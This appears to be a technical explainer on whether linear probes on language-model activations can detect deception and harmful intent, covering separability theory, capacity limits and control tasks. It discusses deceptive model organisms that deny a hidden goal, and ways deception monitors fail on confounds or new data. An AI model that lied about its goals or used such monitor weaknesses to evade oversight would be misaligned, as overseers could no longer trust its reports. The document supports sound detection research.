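# When linear probes can and cannot detect deception and harmful intent in language models

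## What does it mean to read a concept from activations with a linear probe?

A linear probe is a small classifier that reads a neural network's activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to an answer. It uses a weighted sum of them to predict whether some property is present, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense or whether the model's own reply is a lie. Probes became popular in the mid-2010s as a way to find out what networks had learned about language. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length among the early targets. Interest has since spread to safety. A company that runs a language model would like to know when the model is lying or when a user wants help hurting someone, and the text does not always show it. Running a probe also takes little extra compute, because the model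 has already computed the activations.

### Activations and layers

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes one vector for each token, called the activation. The activation has d entries, where d is the width of the layer.

Most current models are transformers, in which each layer adds to a running total instead of replacing it:

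new activation = old activation + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small network inside the layer) transforms each token's vector separately. Every layer adds its results to the same d numbers, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. A late activation is therefore a sum of many contributions, and its individual numbers may not mean anything on their own. A prompt of 50 tokens in a model with 30 layers produces 1,500 activations, so anyone building a probe has to choose which ones to use.

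### How to build a probe

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) starts with 100 harmful prompts from AdvBench, a collection of direct requests for harmful help, and 100 harmless prompts from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. All the AdvBench prompts ended in a full stop and most of the Alpaca prompts did not, so a classifier could have told the two sources apart almost perfectly by the full stop. Llorente-Saguer therefore stripped the closing punctuation.

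Each prompt then has to become one vector. One option is to use the activation of the last token, which in these models can contain information from all the tokens before it. Another is max-pooling, which takes the largest value across all tokens for each of the d coordinates. Either way, this gives 200 labelled points in d-dimensional space.

The probe scores a point x by

s(x) = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

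and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Fitting the probe means choosing the direction w and the offset b. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), a comparison of deception detectors, includes the two commonest methods as its linear baselines. Logistic regression turns the score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and adjusts w and b until the labelled examples are as probable as possible. The difference of class means needs no optimisation at all: average the positive examples, average the negative ones, and subtract. The second method is fast and hard to overfit, but it takes no account of the shape of the two clouds of points. It gives the textbook-optimal direction (Fisher's linear discriminant) when both clouds are equally wide in every direction, and real activations need not be.

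The remaining choice is which layer to probe. Llorente-Saguer fitted a direction at every layer, tried each one on another 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, and kept the layer that did best. The final test used only new prompts, some of them from datasets that had not been used to fit the directions or choose the layer.

Probes for deception often add a step before reading the activations. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) append a follow-up question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" to a conversation, write the model's answer themselves, and take the activations from that point. They often score the conversation twice, once with "Yes." and once with "No.", and use the difference between the scores, which cancels whatever the conversation's topic adds to both.

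### When a separating hyperplane exists

The points where w·x + b equals zero form a hyperplane: a line if d is 2, a plane if d is 3, and in general a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space. Two sets of activations are linearly separable if some hyperplane has all of one set on one side and all of the other set on the other. The margin is the distance from that hyperplane to the nearest example. (Some texts count the whole gap between the classes, which is twice as much when the hyperplane runs down the middle.)

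Two finite sets of points are linearly separable exactly when their convex hulls do not meet. The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages, with weights that are never negative and sum to one. *Support vector machines and Radon's theorem* (Adams, Farnell and Story, 2020) describes the hull in two dimensions as what you get by putting a rubber band around the points.

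Suppose deceptive replies lie at the two left corners of a square with sides of length 2, and honest replies at the two right corners. The hulls are the left and right sides of the square, and a vertical line down the middle separates them with a margin of 1. If the labels of the two bottom corners are swapped, the hulls become diagonals that cross at the centre, and no line can separate the classes. A linear probe that separated them would score both deceptive corners above zero and both honest corners below zero. A linear score at the midpoint of two points is the average of their scores, and the centre is the midpoint of both pairs, so its score would have to be both above and below zero. The same contradiction arises in any number of dimensions whenever the hulls share even one point.

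The other half of the test is that a hyperplane can always separate two hulls that do not meet. Sherstov proves this in *Separating hyperplane theorem* by taking the closest pair of points, x* in one hull and y* in the other. The hyperplane crosses the segment between them at its midpoint, at right angles. If some point of the first hull lay further towards y* than x* does, measured along the direction of the segment, a small step from x* towards that point would stay inside the hull and come closer to y*. This would contradict the choice of x* and y* as the closest pair. The first hull therefore lies entirely on x*'s side of the hyperplane and, by the same argument, the second lies entirely on y*'s side.

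Separability requires a hyperplane to classify every point in a fixed set correctly. Most experiments instead test whether a concept is linearly decodable, meaning that some linear probe predicts it well on new examples, possibly with errors. Neither property implies the other. A hyperplane can separate its training examples perfectly and still do no better than chance on new ones. A few wrong labels can also destroy separability while doing little harm to a useful probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of the labels in their set of 163,016 transcripts are wrong, or about 1,200 labels. A hyperplane that separated the whole set would have to reproduce every one of those mistakes.

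### How to score a probe

Suppose a probe scores 110 replies, 10 deceptive and 100 honest. When the replies are ranked from highest score to lowest, the first four are deceptive, the next three are honest, the next six are deceptive, and the remaining 97 are honest.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. With 10 deceptive and 100 honest replies, there are 1,000 pairs to compare. The top four deceptive replies score above all 100 honest ones (400 pairs), and the other six each score above 97 (582 pairs), so the AUROC is 982/1,000 = 0.982. A random ranking would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect one would give 1.

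This measure requires no choice of threshold, and it does not depend on how common the positives are. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) adopts it for those two reasons. But anyone who deploys a probe has to put the threshold somewhere, and then the numbers look different:

| Threshold | Deceptive replies caught | False alarms | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
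| Never raise an alarm | 0 of 10 | 0 of 100 | 90.9% | 50% |
| Allow one false alarm | 4 of 10 | 1 of 100 | 93.6% | 69.5% |
| Catch every deceptive reply | 10 of 10 | 3 of 100 | 97.3% | 98.5% |

The middle row gives the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate, which is 40%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of positives that the probe flags and the share of negatives that it doesn't flag. It shows that the detector in the top row is useless, whereas plain accuracy makes that detector look good because honest replies are so common.

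A probe can have an AUROC of 0.982 and a catch rate of only 40%, and similar gaps occur in practice. Llorente-Saguer found that a deployed safety classifier with nine billion parameters had an AUROC of 0.94 but a true-positive rate of only 30% at 1% false positives. Llorente-Saguer also calls harmful intent "linearly separable" because AUROCs average 0.982 across 12 models, but in the stricter terms above, that result shows only that it is linearly decodable.

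### The linear representation hypothesis

A linear probe divides activation space with a flat boundary. The usual reason to expect this to detect something as subtle as deception is the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models store concepts as directions in that space. If "this text is in French" has a direction, then activations for French text extend further along it than others do, and adding more of that direction to an activation should push the model towards French.

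*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted two new papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025. It also found that researchers mean different things by the phrase. In the strong version, all the concepts a model uses are directions, but researchers have already found exceptions. In the weak version, only some concepts are directions, which is nearly unfalsifiable because any counterexample could be a concept the hypothesis doesn't cover. Lee and colleagues propose that researchers always specify one model, one layer, one concept and one dataset when they make a claim.

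A probe's accuracy can depend heavily on how the concept is defined. Nanda and colleagues studied a small GPT model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes did poorly at telling black pieces from white ones, with accuracies of 62% to 75%. When the labels were "mine" and "yours" instead, probes on the same model reached 99%. So a probe may fail only because the experimenter chose the wrong concept. Even if a model does store a concept along a direction, a linear function may not be able to read it back out.

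### Deception and harmful intent

Deception here means that a model asserts something it believes to be false, which Hollinsworth and colleagues call a knowing falsehood. They accept three kinds of evidence for what a model believes. The conversation may contain clear proof, such as tool output that the model then misreports. The model may state the fact freely once the experimenter removes a pressure to deny it. Or the model's training could hardly have succeeded without teaching it the fact.

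This definition is narrower than the everyday word. The traditional definition of lying, according to *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also requires that the speaker intend the listener to believe the statement. Both definitions depend on what the speaker believes, not on whether the statement is true. In a story by Sartre, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He has lied, because he believes this is false, even though the comrade happens to be there. Neither definition covers misleading truths. For example, Mary is asked whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend this week and replies that he has been ill for two weeks. He has been ill, but she had a date with him last night.

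Safety researchers worry most about strategic deception, which *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines as systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. This definition could include Mary's reply, but it excludes falsehoods told with no aim of deceiving. Examples are easier to label under this narrower definition, though Smith and colleagues doubt that it removes the problem. A prompt that seems to make a model lie may instead have changed what the model believes, or the model may be playing a character. In either case the label is wrong, and the error corrupts both the probe's training and its score.

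Harmful intent means the user's intent to get harmful help, as far as the request reveals it, and not the model's own intent. A model may represent a request as harmful and still comply with it.

Harmful intent is a property of the prompt, so its label stays the same whichever model receives the prompt, while deception depends on how a statement relates to the beliefs of the model that makes it. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested two model organisms, which are models that researchers train on purpose to show some behaviour. Both denied having the same hidden goal in matching words, but only one had the goal, so only its denial was a lie. A program that reads only the text of the denials cannot tell which one is the lie, whereas a careful reader can usually judge whether a request is harmful. A probe for harmful intent should therefore be compared with simply reading the prompt, while for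 deception there is sometimes no text-based method to compare with.

### Four separate questions

"Can a linear probe detect deception?" runs together several questions that have different answers and call for different evidence.

1. Does a separating hyperplane exist? This is a fact about the points, and the convex-hull test settles it. Extra examples can only make separation harder, because hulls grow and never shrink as points join them.

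2. Can training find it? Take positives at (0, 1) and (4, 1) and negatives at (2, 0) and (6, 0). A horizontal line at height ½ separates them perfectly. The difference of the class means is (−2, 1), and along that direction the positive at (4, 1) scores −7 while the negative at (2, 0) scores −4. The hyperplane exists, and this method misses it. Logistic regression with no penalty on the size of w would find one.

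3. Does it hold on new data? Had Llorente-Saguer left the full stops in, a probe could have passed a test on further prompts from the same two collections and failed on harmful requests typed without punctuation. Data of a different kind from the training data is called out-of-distribution, and nearly everything a deployed monitor sees is of that sort to some degree.

4. Does the model itself use that direction? Lee and colleagues separate the formation of a representation, which probes can test, from its use in producing the output, which they cannot. An activation may carry information left over from earlier layers that nothing later draws on.

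Testing whether a model uses the information a probe reads requires an intervention. In amnesic probing, which Barez and colleagues describe, the experimenter removes each activation's component along the probe's direction w, replacing the activation x with x − (x·w/‖w‖²)w, and then runs the rest of the model. If the model's behaviour changes, it was probably using something that lay along w, though the subtraction may also have damaged other concepts that share the direction. If the behaviour doesn't change, the result is less conclusive, because the same information may be represented elsewhere in the model.

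## How many examples can a hyperplane separate by chance?

Llorente-Saguer's training set was 200 labelled prompts, each a point in a space with far more than 200 dimensions. If the labels had been assigned by coin toss, a hyperplane would very probably still have separated the two classes without error. A perfect fit to the training examples can therefore have nothing to do with harm or deception. To judge how much evidence such a fit provides, we need to know how many arbitrarily labelled examples a hyperplane can separate.

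P points have 2^P dichotomies, or ways of assigning them two labels. Thomas Cover's 1965 function-counting theorem gives the number of these that a hyperplane can realise.

### Cover's recursion

The count is simplest for hyperplanes through the origin, where the probe's score is w·x with no offset. A probe with an offset b also fits this form if you append a 1 to every activation and treat b as one more weight, because w·x + b = (w, b)·(x, 1). Let N be the number of trainable weights, which is d for a probe without an offset and d + 1 for a probe with one.

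The points must be in general position, which means that every subset of at most N of them is linearly independent (no point in the subset is a weighted sum of the others). The number of separable dichotomies, C(P, N), then depends only on P and N, not on where the points lie.

Rotondo, Cosentino Lagomarsino and Gherardi (2019), in *Counting the learnable functions of structured data*, outline Cover's argument. Start with P points and add one more. Take any separable dichotomy of the old points and look at all the hyperplanes that realise it. There are two cases:

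- One of these hyperplanes passes through the new point. Tilting it slightly one way puts the new point on the positive side, and tilting it the other way puts it on the negative side. The old dichotomy becomes two new ones.
- None of them passes through the new point. Then they all have it on the same side, since turning one hyperplane gradually into another would otherwise sweep across it. The old dichotomy becomes one new one.

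So C(P+1, N) equals C(P, N) plus the number of dichotomies in the first case. A hyperplane through the new point has a w at right angles to that point, which leaves w only N − 1 dimensions to vary in. The first case therefore amounts to separating the P old points in N − 1 dimensions, and

C(P+1, N) = C(P, N) + C(P, N−1).

A hyperplane can give a single point either label, so C(1, N) = 2 when N is at least 1. With no weights, no labeling is separable, so C(P, 0) = 0.

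The recursion has the same form as Pascal's triangle. Working back from C(P, N) to a single point takes P − 1 steps, and each step either keeps N or lowers it by one. There are (P−1 choose k) routes that lower it exactly k times, and each contributes 2 as long as some dimension is left at the end, that is, as long as k is at most N − 1. Adding up the routes gives Cover's formula:

C(P, N) = 2 × [(P−1 choose 0) + (P−1 choose 1) + … + (P−1 choose N−1)].

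### Four points in a plane

For points in a plane and a line with an offset, N = 3. All C(3, 3) = 8 dichotomies of three points are separable, and C(3, 2) = 6, so the recursion gives C(4, 3) = 8 + 6 = 14. The formula gives the same count, 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14. Four points have 16 dichotomies, so two of them are not linearly separable.

If the points are the corners of a square, the missing two dichotomies are those that give each pair of opposite corners its own label, as in the earlier example of crossing diagonals. If the corners represent the four possible inputs to a logical function of two variables, these dichotomies are XOR ("exactly one of the two is true") and its negation. Friedland, Metere and Krell (2018), in *A Practical Approach to Sizing Neural Networks*, give this as the usual example of what a perceptron cannot do. A perceptron is a single artificial neuron that thresholds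 a weighted sum, so it computes exactly what a linear probe computes. This report later uses XOR as a model of lying. The count stays at 14 for other arrangements, but the missing pair can change. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line can separate it from them.

Points that are not in general position never have more separable dichotomies than Cover's formula gives. The first lemma in *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) gives the bound for a probe with an offset. Any P points in d dimensions have at most 2 × [(P−1 choose 0) + … + (P−1 choose d)] separable dichotomies, which is Cover's formula with N = d + 1.

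### Why the capacity is twice the dimension

Dividing C(P, N) by 2^P gives the share of dichotomies that are separable. This share equals the probability of getting at most N − 1 heads in P − 1 fair coin tosses.

If P is no larger than N, there are too few tosses to get N heads, so the share is 1 and every labelling is separable. If P = 2N, there are 2N − 1 tosses, so exactly one of heads and tails comes up at most N − 1 times. By symmetry, each is equally likely to be that one, so the share is one half. The perceptron capacity is the number of points per dimension at which the share is one half, so it is 2.

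The coins also show how sudden the change is. Suppose you add randomly labelled points one at a time until no hyperplane can separate them. The largest number that is still separable follows the same distribution as the number of tosses it takes to get N heads. Its average is 2N, a result that the textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) also derives, and its standard deviation is √(2N). For a layer of width 4,096, which is the width of Llama 3.1 8B, and a probe with no offset, that means 8,192 points, give or take about 90:

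| Examples | Share of labellings that a hyperplane can separate |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | all |
| 4,096 | all |
| 8,000 | 98% |
| 8,192 | 50% |
| 8,400 | 1% |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 10⁷³ |

An offset raises N to 4,097 and moves the halfway point to 8,194, which makes no practical difference.

### What perfect training accuracy proves

With 1,000 examples in general position at this width, perfect training accuracy is no evidence about the labels, because a hyperplane could separate the examples under any labeling. With 8,000 examples, it is still very weak evidence. With 10,000, it is extremely strong evidence that the separation is not due to chance.

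It then shows that the labels correlate with something in the activations, which could still be punctuation, such as the full stops in AdvBench. Adding examples makes a chance separation less likely, but it doesn't remove a confound that runs through the whole dataset.

If 1,000 training examples at width 4,096 are in general position, a hyperplane can separate them however they are labeled. So if a probe misclassifies any of them, either the training method failed to find a separating hyperplane, as the difference of class means can, or the points are not in general position.

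Cover's formula counts only error-free separations, so it does not directly apply to a probe that gets 95% of its training examples right. Only a test on new examples can show what such a probe is worth. (The same threshold of 2N also governs whether the training labels settle the label of a new point, which bears on why probes fail on new data.)

### Capacity with a margin

Cover's theorem counts a separation however close the hyperplane is to the nearest example. In 1988 the physicist Elizabeth Gardner extended the count by asking how many random points a hyperplane can separate if every point must lie at least a distance κ from it. Rotondo and colleagues credit Gardner with bringing the methods of statistical physics to this area. They note that these methods typically apply in the limit of infinitely many dimensions, whereas Cover's count is exact for any number. The limit is a good approximation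 for layers with thousands of dimensions.

The margin κ is measured in standard deviations of the data along a single direction. Gardner's points have independent coordinates with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so their projection onto any fixed direction also has standard deviation 1. A typical point lies about √N from the origin. At N = 4,096 that distance is 64, so a margin of κ = 1 is only 1/64 of a typical point's distance from the origin.

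Let α(κ) be the number of points per dimension that a hyperplane can separate with margin κ under random labels. Then

1/α(κ) = (1 + κ²)Φ(κ) + κφ(κ),

where φ is the bell curve of the standard normal distribution, φ(κ) = e^(−κ²/2)/√(2π), and Φ(κ) is the area under it to the left of κ.

The right-hand side of the formula is the average squared shortfall from the margin for a direction chosen without looking at the labels. Each example's score along such a direction, counted as positive when it falls on the correct side, is a standard normal number t. An example with t below κ falls short by κ − t, and an example that already clears the margin counts as zero. Training can make up a total squared shortfall of about N, so P reaches its limit when P times the average equals N. With κ = 0, half the examples fall short and the average is ½, which gives P = 2N again.

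For κ = 1, the right-hand side is 2 × 0.841 + 0.242 = 1.925, so α falls from 2 to about 0.52. At width 4,096, the number of randomly labelled points that a hyperplane can separate drops from 8,192 to about 2,130. For κ = 2, it drops to 820.

A wide margin is therefore better evidence than separation alone, but small datasets have wide margins even when the labels are assigned at random. For 200 random points at width 4,096, the formula gives a margin of about 4.4 standard deviations under such labels. A probe's margin means little without a comparison to the margin that the same activations allow under shuffled labels.

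### Real activations are not in general position

General position is a weak requirement for random points. *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020) lists several common distributions under which it holds with probability 1. But activations are not random points, and they can violate it in a few ways.

The simplest violation is duplication. In models where each token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, two prompts that begin with the same words have identical activations for those words. If the prompts have different labels, no classifier, linear or not, can separate these activations.

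Distinct points can also depend on one another. Suppose one activation is the sum of two others, x₄ = x₁ + x₂, and the probe has no offset. The score of x₄ is then the sum of the other two scores, so when those two have the same sign, x₄ must have that sign too. With a third, independent point x₃ in the set, the probe can produce only 12 of the 16 labellings, compared with 14 for four points in general position in three dimensions.

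The most important case is when all the activations lie in a smaller subspace, with r dimensions. Cover's theorem then applies with r in place of the layer's width. For example, if the activations in a layer 4,096 wide span only 50 dimensions, the capacity is 100 examples rather than 8,192.

Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, generalise this to data made up of several components, each with its own shape. They define the separation capacity as the largest P such that, for almost every choice of P points from the data, hyperplanes through the origin can realise at least half of the ways of dividing them into two classes. They prove that this capacity is twice the smallest linear spanning dimension among the components, where a component's linear spanning dimension is the dimension of the smallest linear subspace that contains it.

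Two consequences are worth spelling out:

- If every activation is a combination of at most s directions from a larger dictionary, the capacity is 2s, however wide the layer is.
- For curved components, the capacity depends on how many directions the curve bends into. A component that is locally s-dimensional has a capacity of at least 2s and may have far more. The points (1, t, t², …, t^(N−1)) all lie on a single curve, yet any N of them are linearly independent, so their capacity is the full 2N.

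This figure is cautious because it depends only on the smallest component. If some activations fill 50 dimensions and the rest fill 3,000, the capacity is 100, because every example in a sample might come from the small component. A sample drawn from both could be separable under most labellings even with well over 100 examples.

In practice, activations rarely lie exactly in a smaller subspace. A little noise in every direction, which rounding errors alone can supply, puts distinct points back in general position and formally restores the capacity of the full width, but the resulting margins can be tiny. If 1,000 examples fill 50 dimensions, almost no random labelling of them is separable. Adding noise in all 4,096 dimensions, with a standard deviation one thousandth of the signal's, makes every labelling separable. But the hyperplane then has to tell the examples apart by their noise, and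 for a typical random labelling Gardner's formula gives a margin of a little under two noise standard deviations, or about 0.2% of the signal's spread. Such a fit doesn't carry over to new examples, because their noise is different.

This is one reason to penalise large weights when training a probe. The weight vector w must have length 1/m to give scores of +1 and −1 to points at a distance m on either side of the hyperplane, so a penalty on its length discourages separations with very small margins.

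### Control tasks

Nobody knows in advance how many dimensions a real model's activations span, so the practical approach is to measure how well a probe does on meaningless labels. The simplest version is to shuffle the labels, retrain the probe and check its training accuracy. Shuffling detects the kind of fit that Cover counted, but not every kind of memorisation. A probe may also learn a separate answer for each word or topic, and those answers also work on new examples because words and topics recur.

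Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, designed a test for this. They studied probes that predict a word's part of speech, one of 45 tags, from the activations of ELMo, a language model of the time. For the control task they drew a random tag for every word in the vocabulary and kept it fixed, so that a word such as "run" got the same arbitrary tag in every sentence. The only way to do well on new sentences is to recognise each word and remember its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

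| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The four probes perform almost equally well on the real task. The control task shows that the larger network can reach almost the same accuracy on arbitrary tags, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about grammar. The linear probe is much more selective, but it still gets 71.2% of the meaningless tags right, so linear probes can memorise too.

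Judging layers by selectivity rather than accuracy can also change which one looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make it easier for a probe to identify the word. Choosing a layer by accuracy alone, as is common, could therefore mean choosing the one where memorising is easiest.

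*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for a baseline but objects that the control task is unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible strategy is to memorise each word's tag and guess for unfamiliar words. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting the model scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real one. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that only the probe can learn random labels. Activations contain the word's identity, so they may be partly responsible for a high control score.

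I think the second objection limits what we can conclude from a low score. Barez and colleagues are similarly cautious about low selectivity, which they take to leave open whether the probe used the concept or something spurious.

Researchers still use control tasks in 2026, and now tailor them to the shortcut they suspect. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) trained small neural networks as probes to read answers from the activations of models with seven to nine billion parameters. On a task about the colours of objects, the correct answer was among the probes' top ten guesses more than 82% of the time, but the probes had relied on some colours being common answers. The control task revealed six such false positives.

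*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will lead to success when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only an activation's position. The paper uses two controls for this. The first gives all activations at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by identifying the position. The second shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any other link between activations and labels. All 50 real probes had a higher AUROC than the second control. The average gap was 0.263 on the Qwen 2.5 model and 0.284 on the Llama 3.1 model.

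The same test applies to deception probes, with scenarios in place of positions. If the lies in a dataset come mostly from some scenarios and the honest replies from others, researchers can shuffle the labels within each scenario and retrain the probe. If the probe trained on the real labels does no better than the one trained on shuffled labels, it has learned to recognise scenarios.

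## When can a hyperplane separate whole categories of activations?

Cover and Gardner considered finite sets of points, but a concept such as harmful intent covers an unlimited number of possible inputs. People can ask for help breaking into an email account in endlessly many ways, and a probe should flag all of them, including wordings that nobody has typed yet. Its hyperplane must therefore have all the activations for such requests on one side. Researchers call the set of all activations that a model produces for one category of input a manifold. The word usually implies a smooth surface, but here the set can have any shape. In practice, researchers only have a sample of its points.

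Neuroscientists studied this problem first. A dog produces a different pattern of brain activity from every angle and distance, and the brain has to recognise all of these patterns as a dog. The set of patterns for one object is called its manifold. *Linear Readout of Object Manifolds* (Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky, 2015) calculates how many manifolds a perceptron can sort when they are line segments or balls. Their *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (2017) extends the theory to manifolds of any shape. The mathematics doesn't depend on neurons, so it applies equally to a language model's activations.

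As with finite sets of points, whether a hyperplane can separate two manifolds depends only on their convex hulls, so a hollow or curved manifold is as hard to separate as its convex hull.

### Random labels on whole categories

If a coin toss assigns one of two labels to each of P manifolds in an N-dimensional space, a hyperplane separates the manifolds by label only when it classifies every point on them correctly. *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* (Cohen, Chung and colleagues, 2020) explains that the probability that such a hyperplane exists drops sharply from 1 to 0 as P/N passes a critical value, called the manifold capacity, α.

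Two extreme cases bound it. If the manifolds shrink to points, α is 2, as in Cover's theorem. At the other extreme, each manifold is flat and extends without limit in D directions. A hyperplane can stay on one side of an unlimited line only by running parallel to it, so the probe's direction w must be at right angles to all D directions of all P manifolds. That uses up PD of the N dimensions. Seen from the remaining N − PD dimensions, each manifold is a single point, so the limit is P = 2(N − PD), which gives

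P/N = 2/(1 + 2D) = 1/(D + ½).

For D = 25 and a layer of width 4,096, the capacity falls from 8,192 points to about 160 manifolds of unlimited size. The capacity for manifolds of intermediate size lies between these bounds. The number of manifolds that a hyperplane can separate still grows in proportion to the width, even though each manifold contains infinitely many points.

Line segments show how capacity falls between the two extremes. Let R be half a segment's length divided by the distance of its centre from the origin. Then

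1/α = ½ + (2/π) arctan R,

so α falls from 2 at R = 0 to 1 at R = 1, and to ⅔ for unlimited lines. The middle value is easy to check. At R = 1 the two ends of a random segment are statistically independent of each other, so P segments are as hard to separate as 2P random points. The limit for points is 2N, which makes P equal to N.

### Anchor points, radius and dimension

For more complicated shapes, the theory replaces each manifold with one representative point, called its anchor point. The direction w of the widest-margin hyperplane separating the manifolds is a weighted sum of the P anchor points, one from the convex hull of each manifold, with signs given by the labels. If each manifold shrank to its anchor point, this hyperplane would not move.

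A manifold gets weight zero if all of it lies farther from the hyperplane than the margin. The others meet the margin plane, which is parallel to the hyperplane and one margin away from it. Some touch this plane at a single point, some along a whole edge or face, and some lie entirely within it.

A manifold's anchor point depends on the other manifolds as well as on its own shape. If the others move, the hyperplane tilts and touches the manifold somewhere else. Chung and colleagues average over all random arrangements and define two numbers:

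- The effective radius R is the typical (root-mean-square) distance of the anchor point from the manifold's centre, divided by the centre's distance from the origin.
- The effective dimension D comes from a random Gaussian vector t inside the manifold's own subspace, which stands for the combined pull of the other manifolds. D is the average squared length of t's projection onto the direction from the centre to the anchor point.

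For a small ball, the anchor point always lies directly opposite t, so the projection keeps all of t's length and D equals the ball's ordinary dimension. For a long needle, the anchor point is nearly always one of the two tips, so only one component of t contributes to D, and D is about 1.

The effective dimension can therefore be far below the number of directions in which a manifold varies. Chung and colleagues give the example of an ellipsoid with ten long axes and 190 axes a tenth as long, which has an effective dimension of about 14. They also examined the activations for one class of photographs in the last layer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier. These varied in 1,023 of the layer's 1,024 dimensions, but an ellipsoid with the same spread along each axis had an effective dimension of about 15. Both figures hold only while the manifold is small compared with its distance from the origin.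 As it grows, the short axes constrain the hyperplane more, and the effective dimension rises towards the number of directions in which the manifold varies.

With R and D in hand, Gardner's formula for points with a margin does the rest. On the scale in which Gardner measures margins, a random w has a component of about 1 along each of a ball's D axes, so its component within the ball's subspace has a length of about √D. The point of the ball nearest the hyperplane is then R√D closer to it than the centre is. Keeping the whole ball at a margin κ amounts to keeping its centre at a margin κ + R√D, so

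α(κ) ≈ α₀(κ + R√D),

where α₀ is Gardner's capacity for points. The 2017 paper refines this by dividing the margin by √(1 + R²), since the points on a ball lie slightly further from the origin than its centre, and it finds the approximation good from about D = 5 upwards. Radius and dimension can compensate for each other. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) states the rule that capacity stays constant as long as R√D does. A manifold with 100 effective dimensions and R = 0.1 is about as hard to separate as one with 25 dimensions and R = 0.2.

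### A worked example

Take R = 0.2 and D = 25, so that each manifold's radius is a fifth of its distance from the origin. Then R√D = 1, and the problem becomes that of separating points with a margin of 1, for which Gardner's formula gave α = 0.52. The refined version lowers the margin to 0.98 and gives 0.53, and the exact formula for balls in the 2015 paper gives 0.54. The capacity is little more than a quarter of that for points. The exact formula gives these values for other radii, all with D = 25:

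| Radius R | Manifolds per dimension | Manifolds at width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (points) | 2 | 8,192 |
| 0.1 | 0.97 | about 4,000 |
| 0.2 | 0.54 | about 2,200 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | about 700 |
| 1 | 0.077 | about 315 |
| unlimited | 0.039 | about 160 |

Chung and colleagues also derive a shorter formula, α ≈ (1 + R⁻²)/D, for manifolds that are not small. In this table, it is close to the correct value when R is at least 0.5, but at R = 0.2 it gives 1.04, almost twice the correct value.

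Suppose a dataset contains 300 kinds of request, some harmful and some harmless, and each kind forms a manifold with R = 0.2 and D = 25. Since 300 is far below the capacity of 2,200, some hyperplane could separate the kinds under almost any assignment of labels, and it would also classify every new wording of those 300 kinds correctly. As with control tasks, success on new wordings may then come from 300 memorised answers. Testing whether the probe has found harmfulness therefore requires kinds of request that were absent from training. If the manifolds extended without limit in 25 directions, the capacity would be 160, and separating 300 of them would be strong evidence that the labels match something in the activations.

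### Unequal categories and rare labels

Real categories differ in size. Chung and colleagues show that the inverse capacity of a mixture is the average of its manifolds' inverse capacities, so the broadest categories affect it most. If half the manifolds have R = 0.1 (capacity 0.97) and half have R = 1 (capacity 0.077), the average inverse capacity is about 7, which gives the mixture a capacity of about 0.14.

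Capacity is higher when the labels are unequal. If only 1% of the categories are positive, the capacity for points rises from 2 to about 19 per dimension, because the probe can use its offset to move the hyperplane away from the negatives. For the 25-dimensional balls with R = 0.2, it rises from about 0.5 to about 6.5. A dataset with a few harmful kinds of request among many harmless ones is therefore much easier to separate by chance than a balanced one. This gain disappears for large manifolds, because it requires the positive share times R² to be well below 1. Otherwise, the capacity stays near 1/D, however rare the positives are.

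The formulas assume that the manifolds have random positions and orientations, but the categories in a language model do not. Prompts about poisons and explosives, for example, probably vary in similar ways. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (Chou, Le and colleagues, 2025) uses a later version of the theory that computes capacity from the actual point clouds and also measures how closely the manifolds' centres and axes align. The 2015 paper also notes that its theory covers fully observed manifolds and does not address how well a hyperplane fitted to a sample will classify the rest, which matters because new wordings can fall outside the hull of the old ones.

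### Capacity for one given labelling

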